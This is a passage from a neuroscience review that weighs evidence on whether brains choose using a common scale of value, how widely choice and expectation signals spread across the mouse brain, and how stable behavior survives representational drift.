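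Most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of food and juice errors rather than only one type. Simulations showed that a network could still learn separate values from such mixtures, even with random connections between the dopamine neurons and the striatum. The data come from a single monkey, so they can't overturn the original finding that the neurons as a group follow value. A better test would follow the same neurons as an animal goes from hungry to thirsty. If they all carry the same error, their responses to a water cue should rise together. If they carry several errors, the rise should be largest in the neurons that respond more to water than to food.

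## The dispute over whether choice needs one scale of value

Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, the vmPFC and the dopamine system often varies with value, but animals might still choose without comparing values on one scale. The main theoretical reason to think they need such a scale is that life involves many trade-offs.

### Counting exchange rates

An animal could store a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods, such as how much water it would give up for some food. With n kinds of goods, it would need

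number of rates = n(n − 1) / 2

or 45 rates for ten goods and 4,950 for a hundred. On a single scale, a hundred goods need only a hundred values. If one food stops being nourishing, the animal has to change one value instead of 99 rates. Sripada calls this the "How else?" argument.

If an animal's exchange rates between goods are consistent, they already define a scale of value. If a fig is worth two nuts and a nut is worth three berries, a fig should be worth six berries. The animal could then measure the value of everything in berries, which would serve as its common currency.

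Real choices are harder than this, because each action has several benefits and drawbacks. A trip to a water hole might bring water and a chance to mate, but it uses energy and risks meeting a predator. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that animals with many needs and many possible actions benefit from representing how much each action is worth.

A fixed order of priorities would be simpler than a single scale of value. Sea slugs eat almost any animal matter, including other slugs' eggs, but while laying eggs they release a hormone that stops them from eating. This protects their own eggs without the slugs having to assign them a value. But fixed priorities can be wasteful. An animal that always put safety before food would give up a huge meal to avoid a tiny risk.

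Some scientists go further and claim that orderly choice is impossible without a single scale. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, discusses an experiment by Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover in which rats chose between sugary water and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats took account of the reward they were giving up, and valued the two rewards together at roughly the sum of their separate values. Shizgal and Conover concluded that the brain must represent all competing rewards on one dimension.

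Spurrett claims only that a single scale of value can make choices more efficient, and the number of exchange rates supports no stronger claim. An animal that encounters only 20 of the 4,950 pairs could learn what to do for each of those 20.

### Choosing by rules of thumb

Hayden and Niv argue that people and animals often use heuristics, or rules of thumb, instead of values. One example is the priority heuristic, in which a person compares options on the most important quality and considers the next most important one only if the difference is too small to matter.

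Suppose someone choosing between any two apartments takes the cheaper one if the rents differ by at least $200, and otherwise takes the one with the shorter commute.

| Apartment | Monthly rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,500 | 45 minutes |
| B | $1,650 | 30 minutes |
| C | $1,800 | 15 minutes |

This person picks B over A and C over B because the rents are close and the commutes are shorter, but picks A over C because A is $300 cheaper. These choices form a circle, so no fixed set of values for the three apartments could produce them.

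Economists object that such a person is easy to exploit. A landlord could charge a small fee for each move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and the tenant would end up in the same apartment with less money. That is a reason to avoid the rule, but people may use it anyway.

Heuristics can also produce signals that look like value. Hayden and Niv give the example of honeybees choosing a new home. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of them, then advertises the site to other bees if it seems good enough. Scouts compete to recruit supporters for their sites until one site wins. A scientist who recorded the scouts' signals would find that they correlated with site quality, although no bee had worked out a site's overall value.

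Sripada accepts that people who use a heuristic don't choose directly by overall value. The priority heuristic still requires some measure of each quality, because the apartment hunter has to judge whether a difference in rent is large enough to matter. But that measure doesn't determine how many minutes of commuting are worth $100.

### Measuring value without using choices

Researchers usually infer values from choices, which creates a problem when they look for value in the brain. Hayden and Niv note that training can change which items people prefer without changing what the items are worth. Suppose the activity of some neurons matches a person's preferences perfectly. If those neurons represent value, their activity should stay the same when training changes only the person's preferences. But researchers can't tell whether value stayed the same unless they can measure it separately from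 preference.

Hayden and Niv call this problem insurmountable, yet they also propose making progress by testing whether value signals add up as values should. Cross and colleagues' experiment with bundles came close to such a test. Its results counted against a fixed scale, so the hypothesis is at least partly testable.

Preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people would choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, yet demand a higher price to sell the second bet. If people consulted the same stored values both times, their choices and prices should rank the bets the same way. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people construct preferences when asked.

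Glimcher (2022) offers another explanation for inconsistent choices. Precise choices use more of the brain's resources, and beyond some point extra precision isn't worth the resources it takes, so a brain could use values efficiently and still choose inconsistently. This explains occasional mistakes more easily than it explains why two methods of measuring value give results that differ in a predictable direction. A defender of value could explain that difference by saying that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, which changes the value a person assigns to the bet. The defender would then have to give up the idea that every method measures the same stored value.

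### Learning actions directly

A policy-gradient learner doesn't need to store the value of each action. Suppose a mouse can press a left or right lever, and its brain holds a weight for each. A common formula, called softmax, turns the weights into probabilities:

probability of left = exp(left weight) / (exp(left weight) + exp(right weight))

Weights of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance of pressing left. So do weights of 12 and 11, because adding 10 to both multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. A scientist who read the weights as values would conclude that the mouse with the larger weights found both levers far more rewarding, though the two mice behave identically.

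After each press, a simple policy-gradient rule changes the weight of the chosen lever by

change = α × (reward − average reward) × (1 − p)

where α is the learning rate and p is the probability the mouse had of choosing that lever. The other lever's weight changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If α is 0.1, the average reward is 0.5 and a left press earns 1, weights of 2 and 1 become about 2.013 and 0.987.

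The sum of the two weights never changes, so it depends only on their starting values. A mouse that began with a weight of 1.5 for each lever could reach 2 and 1, while one that began with 11.5 for each would reach 12 and 11 after the same choices and rewards.

The gap between the weights isn't a reliable measure of value either. On average, each press widens the gap by

2α × (probability of left) × (probability of right) × (left reward − right reward)

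This is positive whenever the left lever gives more, so the gap keeps growing. The mouse will eventually press left almost every time, whether the left lever gives three drops and the right gives two, or the right gives none. A smaller difference in reward only makes this take longer. A mouse that used the softmax formula to compare fixed values of 2 for left and 1 for right would instead keep pressing left 73% of the time.

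Some evidence suggests that animals learn this way. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compared the two kinds of learning in nine mice that were learning to collect a reward after a cue. A policy-learning model fit their behavior better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable settings. But the mice were learning to prepare for a reward and react quickly to it, so the result is weak evidence about how they would choose between two goods.

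Hayden and Niv cite a more relevant experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options was more likely to win and, separately, which of two others was less likely to lose. They then chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing options. Surprisingly, they tended to pick the option that sometimes lost over the one that sometimes won.

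Policy learning can explain this mistake, because people had learned to choose one option and avoid the other. Hayden and Niv's claim that learning values can't explain it holds only for values on a fixed scale. Suppose the winning options are worth 0.75 and 0.25 points on average, and the losing ones −0.25 and −0.75. Someone who measures each option against its pair's average will store 0.25 and −0.25 for both pairs, and make the same mistake. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learned values depend on context, but it can't show that people learned no values.

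### Experience against description

A common scale should let people compare something they know from experience with something they have only read about. For example, they might choose between a new film by a favorite director and an unknown director's film with excellent reviews. In 2023, Basile Garcia and colleagues tested such choices in nine experiments, with checks for poor learning, forgetting and lack of incentive. *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making*, their summary of the work, reports that people gave far too little weight to what they had learned from experience.

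Hwang and Chung (2025), in *Reproduction report of Garcia et al. (2023)*, reproduced most of the original statistics, including those behind the main conclusion. Pioger, Garcia and Palminteri (2025), in *Experiential value neglect is robust to changes in learning architecture*, repeated the experiment three times, with 100 people each time. Participants learned about eight abstract symbols by choosing between them and seeing which won or lost a point. They then chose between these symbols and pie charts showing the chance of winning.

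For each symbol, the researchers found the pie chart that a participant considered equally good. Someone who used their experience perfectly would match a symbol that won 80% of the time to an 80% chart. Plotting the percentages on the matching charts against the symbols' true chances of winning would then give a line with a slope of 1. Someone who ignored experience would match every symbol to the same chart, giving a slope of 0. The researchers calculated a similar slope from choices between two symbols.

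If people learn a policy, they might know which symbol to pick from a familiar pair without knowing how good that symbol is. Pioger and colleagues tested this by having people learn either from fixed pairs or from every possible pairing. Mixed pairs should encourage people to learn a value for each symbol. The slope was still lower for choices against pie charts than for choices between symbols, by about 0.23 after fixed pairs and 0.25 after mixed ones. Showing outcomes as pie charts during learning didn't remove the gap either.

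Pioger and colleagues conclude that the brain processes the two kinds of value differently, and suggest that people avoid the effort of recalling what they learned. But people could avoid that effort even if both kinds of value were on a common scale.

Uncertainty could have a similar effect. Suppose someone isn't sure how often each symbol won, so they move every estimate halfway toward 50%. An 80% symbol then seems like 65% and a 20% symbol like 35%, so the slope against pie charts is 0.5. When the same person compares two symbols, both estimates have moved halfway toward 50%, so the slope is still 1. Garcia and colleagues' checks make poor learning unlikely to explain the whole effect, but a lower slope against pie charts doesn't by itself require two scales.

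### Several systems without a shared signal

The brain seems to have several systems for selecting actions. One plans by predicting each action's outcome, another repeats actions that were rewarded before, and others produce innate reactions, such as freezing at a threat. Sripada considers a case in which a planning system assigns a value of 12 to option A and 4 to option B, while a policy system favors B. The policy system doesn't assign numerical values, so it's unclear how the brain could settle the conflict by comparing values.

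*Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* concludes that a common currency probably doesn't settle conflicts between systems, though some systems may use one internally. On this view, a planning system could compare food and water on one scale, and a reflex could interrupt it without using that scale.

An animal still has to turn these competing recommendations into one movement, since it can't run left and right at once. But the circuits that control movement can resolve the conflict without anything comparing the recommendations' values. For example, the sea slug's hormone settles a conflict between eating and protecting eggs by keeping the mouth still.

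*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that even deliberate choices lack a universal scale. Suppose a university is choosing between two candidates. One has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has scores of 40 and 7. According to the paper, research value and teaching value have no common measure, so the university has to decide which of the two values to use.

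This seems too strict as an account of how people choose. A committee that considered only research would prefer a candidate who scored 62 on research and 1 on the other criterion to one who scored 61 and 10. I doubt many committees would. Committees seem to make at least rough trade-offs, even if they can't state an exchange rate.

### Is a reward signal enough?

Sripada replies that policy learning still uses a common currency during learning, since the rule above needs a single number for reward. Hayden and Niv largely accept this. They acknowledge that adding different rewards requires a common scale, and their criticism concerns the values of individual options during choice. The two sides therefore disagree less about policy learning than the titles of their papers suggest.

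Sripada also argues, less convincingly, that a learned policy conveys information about value, because it shows which actions earn the most. But Sripada's own definition requires a common currency to represent how good the options are, or how much better one is than another. A well-trained policy may do neither, as the lever weights show.

Some reward learners also don't need a single scale of value while they learn. Millidge and colleagues' model uses one only when it has to choose. The dopamine evidence doesn't settle whether brains do the same.

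### Choosing which system to trust

Sripada proposes that when systems conflict, the brain compares the value of relying on each system instead of comparing the options themselves. Suppose following the planning system usually earns 10 points, minus 3 for time and effort, while following the policy system earns 8 with no deduction. Relying on the planning system is then worth 7 points and relying on the policy system is worth 8, so the brain follows the policy system and picks B, even though the planning system rated A three times as high.

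Some experiments support this idea. Wouter Kool and colleagues found that people relied more on planning when accurate choices paid more, but only if planning improved accuracy. If high stakes alone made people plan more, they would have done so in both cases. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths applied a similar idea to heuristics. In their model, people learn how well each strategy works on each type of problem and how long it takes. The model predicted people's choice of strategy better than three simpler models did.

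These results show that people can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of different ways of thinking, but not that every conflict between systems works this way. Kool and colleagues studied competition between planning and a simpler form of reward learning, both of which are usually modeled as using values. A freezing reflex that interrupts a meal is harder to explain this way, because it may take over before the brain compares anything.

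The choice of system could also become a policy. Someone who has often done well by planning at work and relying on habit at home might learn to switch between them automatically, without comparing the two each time. Value would then shape the choice only during learning.

Even if Sripada is right about how the brain settles these conflicts, the brain may not have a centralized objective. An observer could use a signal that ranks planning above habit to determine which system the animal will follow, but not whether the animal prefers food to water.

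### What would count against a common currency

Sripada's version of the hypothesis is harder to refute than the one Hayden and Niv attacked. Even if people choose without comparing the options' values, value may still have been used to train their policy or to select a heuristic or decision-making system. Each possibility is reasonable, but together they leave few behaviors that the hypothesis clearly rules out.

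Sripada addresses this complaint in two ways. First, Sripada treats each area of psychology separately. If strong evidence from several sources showed that people make some kind of choice using fixed rules, or rankings that don't record how much better one option is than another, that would refute the hypothesis for that kind of choice. Second, Sripada ties the general hypothesis to specific claims about how people learn values, compare options, settle conflicts between systems and select heuristics. If evidence overturned all or most of these claims, Sripada would consider the general hypothesis false.

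The specific claims are testable. For example, if people planned more when the stakes were higher, even when planning didn't help, that would be evidence against the idea that they weigh the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes. The general hypothesis is much harder to refute, because it could be true even if several of these claims were false.

The brain could represent value without having a common currency. It might use one scale to learn from rewards, another to compare foods and a third to decide whether planning is worth the effort. These scales would form a common currency only if amounts on one could be converted into amounts on another.

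Researchers could test whether the brain uses one scale of value by measuring how much money a person requires to plan carefully instead of relying on habit, and how much they would pay for a snack. If the person needs 50 cents to plan and would pay a dollar for the snack, they should also plan carefully to win the snack. If such predictions regularly failed, even after allowing for noise and changes in hunger, the brain would probably be using separate scales.

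## How widely choice, reward and expectation are spread across the brain

Most laboratories record from a few brain areas chosen in advance, so they can't tell how many other areas carry the same signals. In 2017, a group of neuroscientists founded the International Brain Laboratory to solve this problem. Twelve of its laboratories trained mice on the same task and recorded from almost the whole brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reported the results.

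### One task, 279 areas

A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and each mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the center. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one. The patch ranged from very clear to invisible. After the first 90 trials, it appeared on one side 80% of the time for 20 to 100 trials, then switched to favoring the other side without warning. When the patch was invisible, the mice could do better than chance only by using their expectation of which side was more likely. They got 58.7% of these trials right.

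The researchers inserted 699 probes into the brains of 139 mice and recorded 621,733 units in 279 areas. Of these units, 75,708 were clearly single neurons. The main analyses used 201 areas with enough of these neurons.

A decoder alone can't separate what a mouse sees from what it does. If a mouse turns the wheel correctly on 90% of trials, a neuron that perfectly reflects its choice will also predict the patch's side 90% of the time. So the researchers also compared each neuron's activity across trials that differed in only one respect, such as trials with the same patch but different choices. The first two rows below come from this stricter test, and the other two from decoders.

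| Signal | Period | How widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 100 ms after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons |
| Upcoming choice | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons |
| Reward or error | First 200 ms after the outcome | Nearly all areas |
| Wheel speed | From 200 ms before movement to 1 second after | 163 of 201 areas |

Signals about the patch reached the primary visual cortex in about 42 milliseconds and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain in 100 to 120 milliseconds. Activity in these midbrain and hindbrain areas built up gradually and also reflected the coming choice. Some of the strongest choice signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, while those in many cortical areas were weaker.

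An area can carry a signal without contributing to the choice, so Meshulam and colleagues go too far in concluding that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems produce the behavior. They acknowledge that they couldn't determine what each system contributes. Long Ding, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the study, made a similar point in The Transmitter's *Everything everywhere all at once*, asking where the information is "actually used for the next decision, for learning."

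The reward signal is also hard to interpret because mice lick when they get water. During rewards, activity in many areas rose and fell together about ten times a second, in step with licking, and this rhythm was missing after errors. Much of the apparent reward signal may therefore reflect movement. One suggested test is to record from mice that have drunk their fill, so that they make the same movements for water they value less.

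### Expectation in early and late areas

Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, used the same recordings to look for the mice's expectations about where the patch would appear. An ideal observer would combine this expectation with what it sees:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

If the patch has been on the right 80% of the time, the odds before looking are 4 to 1 for the right. Suppose the mouse then gets a faint glimpse that is twice as likely if the patch is on the left. That evidence halves the odds to 2 to 1, so the mouse should still choose the right.

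The brain could do this calculation at a late decision stage, in which case early visual areas would need to carry only the evidence. Or areas at every level could exchange their estimates in loops, and the expectation should then appear even in early visual areas.

The researchers tried to decode the expectation from activity between 600 and 100 milliseconds before the patch appeared. Expectations change slowly over many trials, and so do recordings if a probe shifts in the tissue, so the two can match by chance. To guard against this, the researchers also tried to decode expectations based on 1,000 generated sequences of trials that the mouse never saw. A session counted only if decoding worked better for the real sequence than for 95% of the generated ones.

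By this standard, 73 of 242 areas (30.2%) carried the expectation, while chance would produce about 12. When the researchers added imaging data from other mice and applied a stricter correction for testing so many areas, 58 areas (24.0%) remained. They included the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, the primary visual cortex, the OFC, the anterior cingulate cortex and motor areas.

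Findling and colleagues favor loops partly because the expectation appeared early in the visual pathway. They also used Granger analysis, which tests whether one area's past activity helps predict another's activity. Information about the expectation seemed to flow in both directions between the cortex and deeper structures, and from higher areas back to the visual cortex. Closed loops of three areas were more common than expected by chance.

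This is evidence against a model in which the expectation exists only at a late decision stage, but it doesn't prove that the areas compute the expectation together. If one area sends the same signal to a second area quickly and to a third more slowly, Granger analysis can make the second appear to influence the third. A single area could also compute the expectation and send it to the visual cortex to direct attention. Findling and colleagues reply that what the signal is called matters less than its properties, such as its ability to predict choices. But for the question of centralization, it matters whether many areas help form the expectation or only receive it.

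The mice's expectation was also simpler than an ideal observer's. A running average of their own recent choices fit their behavior best, with each choice counting a little under a fifth less than the one after it. Using this average instead of the ideal calculation lowered their accuracy by only about 1.9%. A wrong choice shifted the average in the wrong direction, and the expectation decoded from their brains shifted the same way.

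The signal might therefore be part of a policy, such as "lean toward the side chosen most often lately", rather than a belief about the patch. Findling and colleagues argue that the bias is not a simple habit of repeating movements, because it nearly disappeared when the patch was easy to see. But a habit weighed against the evidence would also fade. If clear evidence favors the left by 100 to 1, a 4 to 1 push toward the right makes little difference.

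There is some evidence that the brain uses signals about past choices. In another task, *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* reports that mice were less likely to repeat their choices when the secondary motor cortex was silenced. This frontal area also carried the expectation in Findling and colleagues' data.

### Copies of a decision

A choice signal can be widespread even if only one area makes the choice. That area could send copies of its decision elsewhere, for example to prepare sensory areas for the effects of the coming movement. Meshulam and colleagues looked for choice signals before the mouse turned the wheel, so any they found can't be sensations caused by the movement. They could still be copies, because a mouse may decide well before it moves.

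In *Brain-wide coordination of internal signals during decision-making*, Bondy, Charlton and colleagues (2025) recorded from up to 20 brain regions at once to study the period before a decision. Three rats heard clicks from both sides and earned a reward for going to the side with more clicks. For each region, a decoder estimated from moment to moment how strongly the rat was leaning towards a left or right choice. In some sessions, the researchers repeated the same click sequences, which let them subtract the average activity for each combination of click sequence and choice.

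Large fluctuations remained, and they rose and fell together across regions, mostly like a single variable. Bondy and colleagues conclude that the brain was carrying out one decision computation rather than several in parallel. They also used motor cortex activity to estimate when the rat committed to a choice. Activity patterns changed across the brain at that moment, so an analysis that ignores the time of commitment will mix activity from while the decision was forming with activity from after it was made.

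We would expect shared fluctuations if many regions reached a decision together through loops, but also if one region made the decision and continually sent its current estimate to the others. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) favor a distributed account in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*. As mice learned to report changes in an ambiguous image, small groups of neurons in most brain areas came to accumulate evidence, in parallel according to the researchers. Parallel accumulation may be compatible with a decision reached through loops if these groups constantly keep one another synchronized.

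### Separating choices from movements

Small movements can also make a choice signal seem more widespread than it is. A mouse that is about to lick left may already be moving its jaw, and the activity of neurons that respond to jaw movement will then predict the choice.

Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, measured this effect using high-speed video and recordings of more than 50,000 neurons. Mice heard high or low tones, waited 1.2 seconds, and then licked left or right for water. Before the tones, a classifier could not predict the choice from video. From midway through the tones until the end of the wait, given one left trial and one right trial, it would tell which was which 66% of the time. Some mice gave their choices away with jaw or paw movements, while others gave few clues.

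The researchers then looked at correct trials on which the video classifier was wrong, such as when a mouse moved as it usually did before licking right but then licked left. On these trials, a neuron's activity should match the actual lick if it tracks the choice, and the classifier's prediction if it tracks the movements. In the anterolateral motor cortex, a frontal area that mice need for choosing where to lick, choice-tracking neurons outnumbered movement-tracking ones by 4.8 to 1. The ratio was 4.3 in the midbrain but only 1.2 in the medulla, the part of the hindbrain that controls face and mouth movements. Small movements therefore explain some of the widespread choice signal but not all of it, unless the cameras missed other movements that predicted the choice.

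Movement signals also differed in timing. On average, activity in the anterolateral motor cortex came about 9 milliseconds before the movements it matched best, while activity in the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and body position, came about 13 milliseconds after them. Most areas contained both neurons that were active before the matching movements and neurons that were active after them. An area with a strong movement signal may therefore help produce the movement, receive sensory signals from it, or both.

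Orsolic, Rio and colleagues (2021) found a similar contrast in mice watching for a change in an image (*Mesoscale cortical dynamics reflect the interaction of sensory evidence and temporal expectation*). Signals related to carrying out a choice were widespread in the cortex, but when the evidence fluctuated and the mice didn't respond, the activity was confined to a few areas.

Expectation signals could have the same problem if mice lean toward the side where they expect the patch. Findling and colleagues could decode the expectation from video of the mice's bodies in 65 of 171 sessions. After subtracting the part of the expectation that the video predicted, they could still decode the remainder from neural activity. This suggests that movement doesn't fully explain the signals, but their video analysis used only tracked body parts and a few measures such as whisker motion. Wang and colleagues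 found that a neural network using the full video explained more than four times as much neural activity as tracking the nose, tongue and jaw did. Findling and colleagues tracked more of the body, but their subtraction may still have missed some effects of movement.

### Silencing one area at a time

Researchers have to interfere with brain areas to find out which ones a mouse needs. *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021) used a similar wheel task, except that patches could appear on both sides. The mouse had to choose the clearer patch, or hold the wheel still if there were none. A laser silenced one of 52 sites on the upper surface of the cortex from the moment the patches appeared until the mouse responded.

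The table compares what neurons in four areas signaled with the effect of silencing each area on one side of the brain. The last column shows how far choices shifted away from the side opposite the silenced area when the two patches were equally clear.

| Area | Neurons that signaled a patch | Neurons that signaled a coming movement | Shift in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 25.2% | 2.8% | 35 points |
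| Secondary motor cortex | 5.6% | 12.0% | 22 points |
| Primary motor cortex | Not found | 15.3% | None |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | Not found | 20.1% | None |

The areas with the most movement-related neurons were not the ones the mice needed for choosing. Silencing the primary motor cortex reduced the wheel's top speed by about 21% but did not change how likely the mice were to respond. Across the cortex, the effect of silencing a site depended on how well its activity signaled the patch, not on how well it signaled a coming movement.

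Timing supports the same conclusion. Brief laser pulses to the visual cortex impaired performance only when delivered up to about 130 milliseconds after the patches appeared, and pulses to the secondary motor cortex only up to about 174 milliseconds. The mice typically responded at about 273 milliseconds. Zatka-Haas and colleagues suggest that these two areas pass visual information to circuits below the cortex, which select the action.

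Their experiment didn't test those deeper circuits, where Meshulam and colleagues found many of the strongest choice signals. Silencing one site at a time could also miss areas that can compensate for one another. The results therefore show that mice can do without many of the cortical areas that carry a movement signal when those areas are silenced one at a time, but they don't show that a single area makes the choice.

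Even an area that mice normally use may be replaceable. In *Mesoscale imaging, inactivation, and collaboration in a standardized visual decision-making task*, Krasniak (2022) scanned the cortex with a laser during the International Brain Laboratory's task and also found that mice needed the visual and secondary motor cortex. But after their visual cortex was permanently removed from both sides of the brain, mice learned and performed the task normally. The visual cortex therefore has a causal role in the task, but it isn't the only representation that can do the job.

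### What a simple task can show about goals

The areas a mouse needs also depend on the task. *Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions* found that in a task combining sights and sounds, silencing visual, lateral sensory and frontal areas each affected choices differently. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that when mice had to make flexible decisions while navigating, silencing areas toward the back of the cortex caused the largest impairments, and silencing motor areas caused much smaller ones.

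Past training may also affect how widely activity spreads across the brain. *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation* points out that laboratory animals have often learned other tasks before the one under study, and that this history can change which cortical areas they need. The International Brain Laboratory's mice had practiced a single task, and the researchers kept only sessions in which a mouse got at least 90% of the clearest patches right. Khilkevich and colleagues saw evidence accumulation spread across the brain only after learning, so some of the widespread activity in the map may result from training.

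The bigger limitation is that the mice's goal never changed. They worked for water on every trial, and the rule for getting it stayed the same. The map shows how widely the brain represents a choice between left and right, but a mouse could make that choice using a fixed policy. The map can't show whether the brain represents the desire for water as widely, or whether the same neurons would guide a search for food.

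Tasks with changing rules come closer to testing this. *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation* describes mice that had to respond differently to a whisker touch in two contexts. Silencing the whisker areas of the somatosensory cortex made them lick less after a touch in both contexts. Silencing the retrosplenial cortex, toward the back of the brain, made them lick more, which suggests that it normally helps hold back a response. However, the reward was the same in both contexts.

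The hungry and thirsty mice in Richman and colleagues' study did switch between goals. Silencing brain areas during that task, first one at a time and then several together, would show how many areas the choice between food and water depends on.

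## Stable behavior from a changing neural code

Most of the recordings described so far followed each neuron for a day or less. They can show which neurons signal a choice or a value on a given day, but not whether the same neurons will do so a month later. In some brain areas, most of them won't, even if the animal's behavior stays the same. Neuroscientists call this gradual change representational drift.

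### A month of recordings

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained five mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. White walls at the start meant a left turn would earn a reward, and black walls meant a right turn would. The mice made few mistakes for weeks, while the researchers imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain.

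On a typical day, about 29% of active neurons predicted the type of trial better than chance, but only about 2% did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. Many neurons also fired at a particular place in the maze, and after several weeks their preferred places had changed almost as much as if the researchers had shuffled the neurons at random. The population as a whole changed much less, and a decoder trained afresh each day did about equally well throughout.

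The evidence suggests that the mice's stable behavior did not depend on a stable minority of neurons. For most of each trial, activity in the 20 least consistent neurons predicted the trial type better than activity in the 20 most consistent ones. The mice also needed this part of the brain for the task. Silencing it in other mice cut their accuracy from about 85% to just above chance, even weeks after they had learned the task.

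Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, found faster drift in an area that many researchers thought identified odors. They followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days and presented the same odors every eight days. Only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses. One set of responses accounted for 94% of the variation in another recorded within a day, 52% after eight days and 8% after 32 days.

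The researchers also measured drift as an angle. If each neuron's response is one coordinate, the whole population's response to an odor is an arrow. Identical patterns are 0 degrees apart, and unrelated ones are 90 degrees apart. The arrow for an odor turned about 1.3 degrees a day.

The patterns evoked by odors the mice smelled daily drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odors, but this difference disappeared once the daily exposure stopped. An odor's importance to the mice had no clear effect on the drift. After the researchers paired an odor with a shock, the mice kept trying to escape from it, even though the pattern it evoked drifted about as fast as the patterns for neutral odors.

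### Slower drift in frontal areas

The neural code seems more stable in the areas that researchers most often link to rules and values. In *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules*, Muysers, Chen and colleagues (2024) imaged the medial prefrontal cortex of eight mice over 24 days. The mice smelled vanilla or coconut and then went left or right for a reward. A decoder trained on neural activity from the first day could still predict the mouse's choice on the last. Neurons also tended to keep firing at the same places along each route, even when the researchers changed which odor signaled which side.

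These results cover only the 48% of neurons that were active on every recording day. They leave out neurons that fell silent, although falling silent is one of the main ways a code can drift. The stable signal was also mostly about position, which affected 68% of the neurons, while the location of the goal affected only 26%.

The evidence for stable value signals is stronger. *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable* (2024) describes recordings of up to 40 weeks from individual OFC neurons in mice choosing between juices. The neurons were highly stable, and the paper estimates that their modest drift would not scramble the circuit within a mouse's lifetime. (This is separate from the reassignment that Xie and Padoa-Schioppa saw when they replaced the juices partway through a session.)

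In *Behavioral perturbations of tuning dynamics in rat orbitofrontal cortex* (Knoll, 2026), rats judged clicks in two tasks, one with varying reward sizes and one with varying delays. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encoded the same information on different days during the part that both tasks shared. In the other parts, they fired at roughly the same times but encoded different information in each task.

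Other frontal neurons changed more. In *The medial prefrontal cortex encodes procedural rules as sequential neuronal activity dynamics*, Ohno, Nomoto and Inokuchi (2025) taught six mice to wait in one arm of a maze before collecting water. Groups of neurons fired in sequences that matched steps of this routine. By the sixth day, the sequences involved largely different neurons than on the first two days, even for similar movements. But the mice were still improving, so the change could reflect learning rather than drift.

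Driscoll and colleagues suggested that areas close to sensation and movement might need more stable codes than the parietal cortex, but the evidence for this is now mixed. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) followed more than 110,000 neurons over 47 days as mice ran through a maze. Activity drifted in all four regions they recorded, including the visual and motor cortex.

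### Changes that a readout doesn't notice

Behavior can survive some drift because different patterns of activity can have the same effect. Suppose a downstream cell adds up the activity of three neurons with weights of 1, 1 and 0. The pattern (3, 1, 0) gives an output of

1 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4

and the pattern (1, 3, 5) gives

1 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 4

The activity of all three neurons has changed, and the one that was silent is now the most active, but the output is the same. The change of (−2, 2, 5) is in the readout's null space, the set of all changes that don't affect the output. A change of (1, 1, 0) is outside the null space and would raise the output from 4 to 6.

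A larger population of neurons can change in more ways without affecting its output. With 1,000 neurons and one readout, 999 of the 1,000 independent directions of change are null, meaning they leave the output unchanged. If a change is equally likely to point in any direction, on average only a thousandth of its squared length affects the output. As Driscoll and colleagues point out, drift can therefore have little effect on the readout even if no mechanism confines it to the null directions. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* adds that individual neurons carrying redundant information can change substantially without disrupting the code.

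How neurons change also matters. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a readout's total on left-turn trials, and any total above 0 means "left". If five of them stop responding, the total is 5 and the readout is still correct, but if those five switch their preference to right turns and subtract 1 each, the total is 0 and the readout fails. In the parietal cortex, neurons often gained or lost a preference, but fewer than 5% switched their preference from one type of trial to the other. A decoder trained on one day therefore stayed above chance on later days, although its accuracy fell.

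Above-chance decoding accuracy isn't enough to explain the mice's nearly perfect performance. However, the decoders used at most 100 neurons, and their accuracy rose with the number of neurons, so a fixed readout of the whole area might stay accurate for longer.

A fixed readout would do much worse in the olfactory cortex. A classifier using the first 200 milliseconds of the response identified 74% of odors on the day of training and 33% after 32 days, where chance was 25%. A mouse that recognizes an odor after a month must therefore use something other than a fixed readout of this region. It might rely on the olfactory bulb, which sends signals to the olfactory cortex and several other regions. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found that responses there were relatively stable over six months.

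### Readouts that follow the code

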